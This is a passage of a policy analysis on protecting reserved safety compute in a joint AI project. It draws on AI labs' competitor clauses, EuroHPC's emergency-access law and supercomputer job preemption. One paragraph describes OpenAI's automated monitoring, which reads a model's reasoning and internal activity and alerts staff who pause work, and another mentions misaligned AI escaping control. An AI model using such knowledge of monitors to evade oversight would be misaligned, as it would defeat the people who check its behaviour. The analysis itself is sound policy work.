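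Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, thinks the company is right to care less about having the best model. She told The Irish Times that OpenAI's advantage now lies in the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT and are unlikely to switch. That argument may suit a company with shareholders, but it applies poorly to a joint project, which governments would presumably found to control how the most capable AI develops. Gaining more loyal customers would be a weak reason for such a project to interrupt safety research.

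### Where the chips went when OpenAI slowed down

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks for safety reasons. It also restricted an unreleased model called Astra to more secure systems because early tests suggested the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the company's allocation of chips to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, using about 85% of the chips that Astra's class had lost.

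Those percentages imply that Astra's class had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI sorted the chips by model, so its figures do not show how many went to safety research. But they suggest that when a joint project halts a training run, other work will take up the freed accelerators within days unless the charter has already assigned them.

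### Newer figures for safety compute

The August measures also included a 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the promised 20% for alignment. OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its most capable models. The system reads a model's written reasoning, looks for suspicious signs in its internal activity and alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run a model) being monitored. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert this figure into a share of that total.

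The monitoring requires ongoing compute, and the amount grows as powerful models are used more. If the hypothetical project used 30,000 accelerators for monitored inference, the monitors would need about 6,000 more. If management counted those 6,000 toward the reserved safety share, the safety teams would have 14,000 accelerators left for research, even if management never reclaimed any of the share. A charter should therefore specify whether monitoring counts toward the share.

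Anthropic's 6% has a different denominator, the compute used for AI research in one week. Anthropic measured this share but did not pledge to maintain it. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), the company will publish its measures regularly and plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI's pledge had no such arrangement, and outsiders had to rely on anonymous employees for information.

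Larsen and Dean describe in more detail how such a count might work. A company would log every job in a database with its chip-hours, its owner, and the code and data it used. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the totals every two weeks, say, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research, and an independent auditor would check them.

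The example disclosure shows how much the categories matter. Research that does little for capabilities gets 4% of the compute, and classifiers that detect misuse get another 4%. Counting both as safety would double the safety share to 8%. A further 7% of the compute is switched off or otherwise idle. If the same share were idle in the hypothetical project, 20% of the accelerators in use would be 18,600, while 20% of all accelerators would be 20,000.

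Larsen and Dean warn that a company under pressure would find ways around the basic method, for example by misclassifying capability work. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it would be 6,000 accelerators in the hypothetical project, or 30% of the reserved share. Assigning particular machines to the safety teams would make auditing easier, because auditors could check the work on those 20,000 accelerators instead of classifying everything that runs on all 100,000.

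## Company safety rules that loosen when a competitor moves first

Altman did not have to meet any written test to declare the "code red". AI companies' safety frameworks contain something closer to one. In these documents, a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will apply to models that have them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. These rules are the closest existing texts to a preemption clause that a rival's advance could trigger, because they let a company do less for safety when its competitors do less, although they don't move any compute.

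### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

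OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders approve or reject the recommendations of internal safety advisers, and a board committee oversees those decisions. No outsider has to agree that the rival's system is dangerous or that OpenAI's response is safe.

The trigger is fairly easy to check, because a release is public and outsiders can test the model. Progress inside a rival's data centre is much harder to observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a more capable model looks just like one answering users' questions.

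OpenAI's last condition limits how far it can loosen its safeguards. If the rival's filters block 80% of dangerous requests, for example, OpenAI could lower its own from 99% to 85% but not to 75%. But the clause has no end date. If the rival withdrew its model a month later, OpenAI would have no deadline for going back to 99%.

### Anthropic's duties when it is ahead

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy listed the protections that each level of capability would require and committed the company to pausing development if it fell short, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

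Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up its promise because competitors might act this way, though it says this has not happened yet.

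Anthropic loosened its safety policy by amending it, so it needed no exception. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A joint project that could amend its charter this easily would have little need for a preemption clause.

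The current policy's appendix on competitors covers three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
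| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

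Neither duty to delay applies in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but has not promised to.

The two companies' rules also differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has behaved badly before it may loosen its safeguards, so it keeps them if it is unsure. Anthropic may continue in the same situation, because it has to delay only when it has good evidence about its rivals. A charter that protects a reserved safety share should follow OpenAI's approach and leave the accelerators with the safety teams unless someone proves that the trigger condition has been met.

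Anthropic concedes that the test has been hard to put into practice, even the part that concerns its own models. That part can be met if AI doubles the pace of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, a year at double pace would bring a factor of 81. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the previous day stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, and they show how much a trigger depends on whether it counts forecasts or only observed events.

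Even so, Anthropic may have no duty to delay. The duty would apply only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that same month that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Google DeepMind's rule is the loosest of the three. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company can rely on this exception without announcing it and before any rival has released anything.

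### A promise to help a rival and a panel to verify AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter took the opposite approach to a competitor's lead. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety precautions.

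Under this clause, a rival's advance would give OpenAI a reason to slow down. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help, and a company losing a race has a motive to find fault with the leader. When Google's Gemini 3 pulled ahead in 2025, OpenAI responded with the "code red".

Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with self-interested judgment more directly in October 2025, when they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Their contract made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. For example, OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until it did, so it stood to gain from an early declaration.

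Of these rules, only this one requires one party to declare the trigger and a different party to verify it. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and the bargaining power to insist on a check. A joint project's safety teams would have neither, so the governments that write the charter would have to insist on a check for them.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so a finding of AGI no longer ends them. The payments now depend on a date instead of an event that the two companies might have disputed for years. A preemption clause can also have a fixed duration, which would reduce disputes because "seven days" leaves less to argue about than "until the competitive threat has passed".

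### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down without waiting for its rivals. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of his essay in which he explains that Anthropic wanted higher standards of alignment and security, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

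Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said the delay had already freed staff for monitoring and security work and helped the company fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He recommends that the law require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

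Neither measure has a stated exception for when a competitor pulls ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* contrasts this with an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did too. The blog had dismissed that pledge because at least one rival would always refuse. Anthropic could still avoid the new measures' limits in another way, because it alone decides when its security is good enough and what counts as safety work.

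Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The blog still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the chips for later stages of training. An auditor with access to the job logs could answer that question quickly.

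In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated what the two measures would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
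| 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months later; 3.5 to 5 months later |

Each day that Anthropic postpones pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only about an hour and a half, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate somewhat underestimates the effect. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new AI model, but only if Anthropic keeps it up, which it has not promised to do.

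Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close. Index funds had to buy the shares, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approved. It does count against the idea that any company that slows down alone will immediately see its shares fall. Investors might react differently to a six-month delay.

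### Whether one company's restraint lowers the total risk

Companies defend competitor clauses by arguing that restraint by one company alone may not make the world safer. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the argument with rough numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when your company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome to 60%.

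That settles the case against stopping altogether. The case for a delay depends on how much safety it buys and how much of the lead it costs:

chance of a good outcome = (1 − q) × a + q × b

Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of getting there first, and the chance that things go well is 80% if the company wins and 60% if the rival does. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 72%. If a delay raises the company's 80% to 85%, it is worthwhile as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below 52%, which is 12 percentage points higher than before. The 80% and 60% are RogerDearnaley's guesses, and the 40% and 85% are assumptions added here. Still, the calculation shows why "a competitor would gain" is not enough to justify an exception. The company also has to show that the competitor would gain enough to outweigh the safety benefit of the delay.

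Another weakness is that every company can see itself as the careful one. If two rivals each believe that AI is safer in their own hands, each will conclude that it should not stop, although both might prefer that both did. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. One possible outcome in the model is this kind of standoff, in which both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other would take advantage.

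Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practice can spread as well. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says these companies then almost always become more interested in them. The evidence is his own account. But thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, OpenAI followed, though neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised.

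Whether it makes sense to loosen safety rules also depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Once a careless rival has released such a model, strict filters on everyone else's models prevent less harm, and OpenAI's clause makes some sense. The clause makes less sense for misaligned AI. Each company's system could escape control by itself, so a second poorly controlled system adds to the danger from the first.

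A rival's careless release is an even weaker reason to cut safety research than to relax filters. It may make another company's filters less useful, but it doesn't reduce the value of knowing how to align a model. If researchers publish what they learn, the careless rival can use it too. A joint project therefore can't justify reclaiming its reserved safety compute just by citing clauses that let companies relax their filters.

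### How one exception leads to the next

Critics attacked OpenAI's competitor clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The clause is more worrying in combination with the other companies' rules, because all three companies could weaken their safety rules without breaking them. Suppose a new developer releases a powerful model with almost no safeguards. OpenAI confirms this, announces an adjustment and lowers its own safeguards to just above the newcomer's. If OpenAI can then no longer argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors lapses, because that duty applies only when all of them are careful. Google DeepMind can then point out that other organisations no longer follow similar protocols.

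OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival keeps companies from endlessly loosening their safeguards in response to one another. If every company had the same condition, all of them could loosen their safeguards almost to the level of the first careless developer, but not below it. The public announcement exposes OpenAI to criticism, but it also gives competitors the evidence they need to use their own exceptions.

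One company can start the loosening alone, but reversing it would be harder because each of the others could then refuse to restore its safeguards until the rest had.

Nor does OpenAI's condition about overall risk prevent the combined effect. Suppose five developers each run systems that could independently cause a catastrophe, and p is each developer's chance of causing one in a given year. Then

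total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If the careless developer's risk is 10% and each of the other four has a risk of 1%, the total is 13.5%. If one of the four loosens its safeguards and its own risk rises to 3%, the total rises to 15.3%. The company might well call that increase of less than two percentage points too small to matter. If the other three do the same, the total reaches 20.3%, about 50% higher than at the start, although each company added less than two points and could call its own contribution minor.

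These probabilities are invented, and the calculation applies only to dangers that add up, such as loss of control. Still, it suggests a better test than OpenAI's. A company that wants to use its exception should estimate the risk if every competitor with a similar exception used theirs too. In this example, the first company would have to justify an increase in risk of nearly seven percentage points instead of less than two.

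Companies can also react to exceptions that nobody has used yet. Anthropic withdrew its promise in anticipation of a situation that, by its own account, had not arisen. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, preferred this open withdrawal to a quiet breach later, and the honesty deserves credit. But competitors can now cite the withdrawal as a reason to expect less restraint from Anthropic, and relax their own rules before anyone has released a dangerous model.

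## EuroHPC: emergency access written into the law of a joint supercomputer project

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is one of a few computing projects with several governments as members. It buys supercomputers and shares out time on them, mostly for science. It reserves nothing for AI safety, but its founding law requires it to provide computing time when the European Union asks for it in an emergency. Since January 2026, it must also guarantee some researchers access to very large AI data centres.

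### Who pays and who holds the machine time

The EU set up EuroHPC in Luxembourg in 2018. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) lists 35 participating states and three private members. EuroHPC's supercomputers include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain.

The current founding law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), divides the time on each machine according to who paid for it. The Union pays up to 50% of the cost of a high-end machine and receives the same percentage of its computing time. For a mid-range machine, which is at least about a tenth as powerful, the limit is 35%. The host state, or a group of states that share the cost, pays the rest and gets the remaining time.

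EuroHPC's Governing Board decides who may use the Union's share. Most of it goes to researchers who apply through open calls, and independent experts review their proposals. Paying commercial users may have no more than 20% of the share. A joint AI project could adopt a similar limit, so that a surge in paying demand like the one for OpenAI's images could not take compute from research.

The host allocates its share of a machine's time under its own rules. PetaSC, the consortium that runs the Discoverer machine in Bulgaria, has 65% of the machine's time, and EuroHPC has 35%. PetaSC's *Access Policy of the Discoverer supercomputer* (2024) lists discretionary access from the consortium's chairman as one way to get time on the machine. One machine can therefore have two sets of exceptions, each controlled by a different body.

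### The emergency clause, Article 17(9)

Under Article 17(9) of the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC's Executive Director "shall grant" direct access to the supercomputers when the Union requests it. Direct access skips the open calls, where applicants for "extreme scale" access may wait six months after the deadline for a decision, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

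The trigger is broad. The Union can request access for health, climate or other emergency services that it considers essential, for emergency and crisis management, or for cases that it considers essential to its security and defence. A pandemic would clearly qualify, and the regulation's preamble mentions the use of supercomputers against COVID-19. A security case need not be an emergency. If the Union considered another power's AI a threat to its security, it could request access to the supercomputers to train its own model, and Article 17(9) would not require it to prove that the threat was imminent.

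The Union can invoke emergency access, and the European Commission represents the Union within EuroHPC, so the Commission would presumably make the request. In most cases, it would also judge whether the trigger had occurred. The Executive Director is supposed to act independently but has no stated power to refuse. The Director also depends on the Commission for the job, because the board chooses from the Commission's list of candidates and can extend the Director's term or dismiss the Director only if the Commission proposes it.

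Article 17(9) does not cap the computing time the Union can take, and it is not entirely clear whether the Union can take the host states' time as well as its own. The better reading is that it cannot, because the clause belongs to an article on allocating the Union's time, and the board that sets the terms has authority only over that time. However, the wording covers access to "the EuroHPC supercomputers", not only to the Union's share of them. Even on the narrower reading, the Union could take up to half of the time on a high-end machine, including time that researchers had already won.

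The clause also sets no end date and requires no compensation for the lost computing time. The preamble even refers to access "on a temporary or permanent basis". A preamble is not binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles. The same wording in the hypothetical AI project's charter would let the invoker take all 20,000 reserved accelerators permanently.

Wording this broad can be defended because nobody can list every future disaster in advance, and a delayed physics simulation usually matters less than a delayed epidemic forecast. It also makes sense to put the power in a law that is hard to amend and the numbers in a policy that is easier to correct. The Council of the European Union did this by leaving the terms of emergency access to the Governing Board, so the researchers' protection depends on what the board writes.

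### From a small percentage to no stated limit

The board's first Access Policy, which predates the 2021 regulation, was stricter than Article 17(9). According to slides from ENCCS (2021), the Swedish competence centre for supercomputing, the board could grant "a small percentage" of access time without a call in exceptional cases, such as strategic European initiatives or a crisis. The policy therefore protected users with a board vote and a cap, although the cap was vague.

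Article 17(9) moved the decision to grant access from the board, where the states have votes, to the Union and the Executive Director. It sets no cap, so any cap now has to come from the board's policy. A cap there is weaker protection than one in the regulation, because the board can change its policy whenever it meets. EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, a running list of publications, includes a fourth amendment from April 2025, nine months after the third was published.

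The regulation also leaves open what happens to jobs that are already running. ETP4HPC, one of EuroHPC's private members, argued in *HPC for Urgent Decision-Making* (2022) that supercomputer centres were not equipped to support urgent decisions and needed, among other things, the ability to interrupt running jobs. In its *Urgent Computing Policy recommendations whitepaper* (2024), the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center was still proposing a protocol for urgent access to Europe's top machines. The Union seems to have had a right to emergency access for some years before the centres had an agreed way to provide it.

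Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Union has ever used Article 17(9). The newest entries in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, from July to November 2026, include no grant of emergency access. This is only weak evidence that the clause has not been used, because the list consists largely of board decisions and the Executive Director can grant access without one. A joint AI project could avoid this uncertainty with a rule that each use of its preemption clause be announced within a day or two.

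### Destination Earth and the slower route for strategic projects

Article 17(8) creates a second exception to the open calls, for projects that the EU considers strategic. The main example is Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital replica of the planet for studying natural processes and human activities. *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* gives Destination Earth 5% of EuroHPC's time on each of five machines. If EuroHPC holds half of a machine's time, that is 2.5% of the machine's total time.

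The 5% is half of the 10% that EuroHPC may give to strategic projects. The board's decision attributes this limit to the regulation, but the 2021 text has no such figure. It may come from the rules for strategic projects that the board adopted in June 2022.

| Part of the clause | Emergency access, Article 17(9) | Strategic access, as granted to Destination Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency service, a crisis, or a security or defence case | A project of strategic importance to the Union |
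| Invoker | The Union requests; the Executive Director must grant | The project applies; the Commission and the Director assess it; the board decides |
| Extent | No cap in the regulation | 5% of EuroHPC's time on each machine, and the other half of the allowance while no other project needs it |
| Duration | No end date | Two years, then a new decision |
| Repayment | None | None, but EuroHPC can reduce the share if the project leaves it unused |

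Destination Earth applied on 1 October 2024 and the board decided on 27 November, eight weeks later. That would be far too slow for an earthquake but is fast enough for a threat that develops over months, such as a competitor's progress. A joint AI project could have two procedures, with a quick decision for outages and a board vote for threats from competitors.

Renewals have let the exception outlast its two-year limit. The board first selected Destination Earth in November 2022, renewed its access in 2024 and has now renewed it for 2027 and 2028, which will bring the project's special access to six years. The limit gave the board regular chances to reconsider, and the cap kept the effect on other users small throughout. The cap therefore matters more than the end date if a preemption clause allows renewals.

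### Notice and excuses in the hosting agreement

A machine's operator also needs to know when its users will change. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), a draft contract for mid-range machines, requires EuroHPC to give the operator at least 15 working days' notice when the board changes access rights to the Union's share. That is enough time to finish many jobs and save the progress of the rest. But the rule covers board decisions, and the Executive Director grants emergency access, so the operator probably could not insist on the notice period.

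In the hypothetical AI project, three weeks' notice would be three times as long as a seven-day seizure and would make the clause useless in an outage. The delay would do little harm before a planned product launch or when a rival seemed to be catching up, and the safety teams would lose hardly any unsaved work.

The draft contract also defines an emergency for the operator, far more strictly than Article 17(9) does for the Union. An operator can excuse a failure as force majeure only if the event was unforeseeable, exceptional, outside its control and unavoidable despite due diligence. Defective equipment, late deliveries, strikes and financial difficulties do not count unless a force majeure event caused them. The operator must immediately report the event, its likely duration and its expected effects.

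A joint AI project could use nearly the same definition as its trigger for outages. Management could then reclaim safety compute after a flood, but not because a chip supplier was late or the budget had run short. Developers most often run short of compute for those last two reasons, and better planning could prevent such shortages.

An operator that seriously or repeatedly misses its obligations may owe EuroHPC damages:

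damages = 0.20 × cost of a computing hour × hours of failure

with a maximum of €1 million a year. EuroHPC has no matching duty in the regulation to compensate researchers who lose their time to an emergency request. If a joint AI project wanted managers to hesitate before using its clause, it could charge their own budget by a similar formula, in accelerator-hours instead of euros.

### The research guarantee for AI gigafactories

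In January 2026 the EU's governments added a new kind of facility, the AI gigafactory, to EuroHPC's law. A gigafactory is a data centre large enough both to develop very large AI models and to run them for many users. The Council of the European Union (2025) gave the example of one with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest of EuroHPC's existing "AI factories". A gigafactory of that size would be about as large as the hypothetical joint project.

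Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Union pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more states pay at least as much. A consortium, which may include private companies, covers the rest and the running costs. The public funders receive computing time in proportion to what they paid. In a gigafactory with 100,000 chips, the Union could have the equivalent of 17,000 chips, the states 17,000 or more, and the consortium up to 66,000.

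Article 12b(15)(c) requires the Governing Board to reserve part of the Union's computing time for Union-funded research and innovation projects, with "guaranteed availability and scheduling priority". This is the closest thing in force to a reserved safety share, because it legally guarantees computing power for research inside a large AI facility.

However, the guarantee sets no minimum amount of time. Researchers would have the equivalent of 3,400 chips if the board reserved 20% of the Union's time, but only 170 if it reserved 1%, and the board could argue that it had still complied with the law. Other users will also want this time. For example, the Union may give free access to European projects that develop open frontier AI models, so safety researchers could be competing with model developers.

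The category of protected work is also wide. It covers Union-funded research in any field and does not expressly exclude security research. A defence project with a Union research grant might be able to use the reserved time even when there is no emergency. Reserved safety compute would have the same weakness if safety work were loosely defined.

Article 12b(14)(c) also requires the board to write specific rules for security projects, and it is debatable whether those rules must respect the research guarantee. The guarantee applies when the board determines "the conditions of the Union's access time" under paragraph 14. That phrase matches the paragraph's first item, on general conditions, while the security rules are a separate item. A narrow reading would therefore let the board exempt security projects from the guarantee, while a broad reading would apply the guarantee to everything the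 board decides under paragraph 14. The broad reading seems better, since researchers could hardly rely on a guarantee that any security rule could cancel.

### Whether emergency access reaches the gigafactories

Article 17(9) applies to "EuroHPC supercomputers", which the 2021 regulation defines as systems that EuroHPC fully owns, or co-owns with participating states or a consortium of private partners. Whether a gigafactory fits this definition depends partly on how the Union pays. The Union can fund part of the equipment, which EuroHPC then owns for at least five years, or it can commit to buying computing time, which gives EuroHPC no ownership. In the second case, Article 17(9) almost certainly does not apply.

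Gigafactories that EuroHPC part-owns are a harder case. EuroHPC would co-own the computing equipment with a consortium, which resembles the definition of a EuroHPC supercomputer. But in the 2021 text, a "consortium of private partners" is a group that buys an industrial-grade supercomputer with EuroHPC, and a gigafactory consortium has a separate definition. The Council of the European Union also listed gigafactories alongside EuroHPC supercomputers in one paragraph of the amendment, as if they were different things, and gave gigafactories their own rules for security projects. Those rules would be partly redundant if the emergency clause already applied.

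Article 17(9) probably does not apply to a newly built gigafactory. It may still apply to one that grew out of an existing AI factory, at least for the machines that EuroHPC already owned. The practical argument for applying it more widely is that the Union would want its most powerful computers in a severe crisis, and it would be odd if it could demand time on the older machines but not on the newer ones it had helped to pay for.

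If both rules applied, the research guarantee would probably prevail over the emergency clause. Lawyers generally prefer specific rules to general ones and later rules to earlier ones, and the guarantee is both more specific and later. The two rules are also compatible in most cases. The Executive Director must grant emergency access on the board's terms, and the board must include the guarantee in its terms for gigafactories. Emergency users would then take the Union's unreserved time first. With 3,400 of 17,000 chips reserved, they could use 13,600 without taking any reserved for research.

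Article 16(1) makes the general rules on who may use the supercomputers "without prejudice" to the emergency clause, Article 17(9), so the clause overrides those rules. But the guarantee has no such phrase, although the same 2026 amendment rewrote Article 16(1) and kept the phrase there. The amendment also removed the requirement that the supercomputers focus on civilian applications, so defence users may now have less need of an emergency clause.

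The dispute would arise only because neither article mentions the other. A joint AI project could avoid this by stating in its charter which compute it will reclaim first in an emergency and how much of the safety share it can never reclaim.

### Votes, audits and the Court of Justice

The states have much more influence over the rules for emergency access than over any particular use of it.

| Decision | Who has to agree |
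|---|---|
| Access conditions for supercomputers | The Union and at least half of the participating states |
| Access conditions for gigafactories | The Union and at least 55% of EU member states, with at least 65% of their population |
| Decisions on a gigafactory's public governance body | 75% of all votes, with the states' votes weighted by their funding |
| A request under Article 17(9) | No vote |

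New conditions for supercomputers would need the support of 18 of the 35 participating states, and those for gigafactories would need 15 of the 27 EU members. The Union has half of the votes and must cast them as a block, so it cannot pass anything alone, unlike the United States, which would have 52% of the votes in Forethought's proposal.

The Commission can, however, block any decision. If the states wanted to cap emergency access at 10% of the Union's time, they would need the vote of the Commission, whose own requests the cap would limit. The states can likewise refuse to relax an existing cap. Either side can therefore block changes to the initial rules, which is a reason to settle the limits in the charter before anyone uses the clause.

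Outsiders would have trouble detecting misuse quickly. Each operator must send the Governing Board an audit report by 31 January, with data on how access time was used in the previous financial year. For gigafactories, the data cover only the Union's time. If the Union took over a machine in the first week of January 2027, the audited figures might not reach the board until the end of January 2028, almost 13 months later. The draft hosting agreement sets a later deadline of 31 March, although it also requires regular usage reports and auditable records. A monthly report would suit a safety share better, and operators could compile it from the same records.

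The Court of Justice of the European Union can settle disputes under the hosting agreements for both supercomputers and gigafactories. The parties to these agreements are EuroHPC and the organisations that host the machines or represent the gigafactory consortium, so a host could go to the court if an emergency request cut into its own share. A research team that lost computing time is not a party. It could complain to the European Ombudsman, who cannot overturn a decision, or try to challenge the decision in court under general EU law by showing that it concerned the team directly and individually. A judgment could easily take more than a year.

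The safety teams of a joint AI project would be in a similar position, and as employees they might also hesitate to sue their own managers. The charter could name an independent body to bring the case for them, and require the project to return the accelerators on time even if the case was still open.

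## Urgent jobs on supercomputers and urgent observations on telescopes

EuroHPC's law entitles the EU to computing time in an emergency, but it doesn't specify what happens to the jobs already using the machines. Supercomputer centres have been working on that problem since at least 2006, mostly for storm and flood forecasts, which are useless if they arrive late. Large telescopes have a similar problem, because an exploding star may fade before the next free slot in the schedule.

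### How a scheduler stops a running job

People who use a supercomputer submit jobs to a queue, and a program called a scheduler starts each job when enough of the machine's computers, or nodes, are free. The most common scheduler, Slurm, can also preempt jobs, which means stopping them while they are running to make room for others. SchedMD's *Preemption*, a page of the Slurm manual, explains how. Preemption is off by default, so a centre has to turn it on.

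An administrator ranks the queues or classes of job to set which jobs can displace others. When a high-ranking job arrives, Slurm checks whether it can start on free nodes. If it can't, Slurm simulates stopping lower-ranking jobs one at a time until there is enough room, then goes through the list again to avoid stopping more jobs than necessary. For example, if an urgent job needs eight nodes and the candidates are using two, four and eight, Slurm will stop only the eight-node job.

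The administrator also chooses what happens to a job that has to give way. *SPRUCE*, by Beckman, Nadella and colleagues, describes the drawbacks of the main methods.

| Method | What happens to the job | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | The scheduler ends it | The user loses all unsaved work and has to submit the job again |
| Kill and requeue | The scheduler ends it and puts it back in the queue | It starts from the beginning unless the program saved checkpoints |
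| Suspend | It pauses in memory and continues later | It still takes up memory, and its network connections may time out |
| Checkpoint and requeue | The system saves the job's state, then stops it | Saving can take 30 minutes or more on a machine with a large memory |

Suspending a job is the least disruptive way to preempt it, according to *PREEMPTPOLICY types*, a page in Adaptive Computing's manual for another scheduler, Moab. But suspension may not be possible on AI chips. In the mailing-list discussion *Avoid killing GPU jobs during preemption*, a Slurm user writes that Slurm cannot suspend jobs on GPUs, the most common accelerators, and can only kill and requeue them. This is one user's remark, but if it holds for a joint project's scheduler, the safety teams would have to rely on their own checkpoints to resume their work.

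Two other settings determine how much work a job loses. A grace period warns the program so that it can save its progress before the scheduler kills it. Slurm's default is zero seconds. Administrators can also set how long a job must run before it can be preempted. NC State University protects every job for its first 30 minutes, so that the scheduler can't keep restarting a job before it makes any progress. After that, the scheduler preempts the most recently started job first, because it has the least work to lose.

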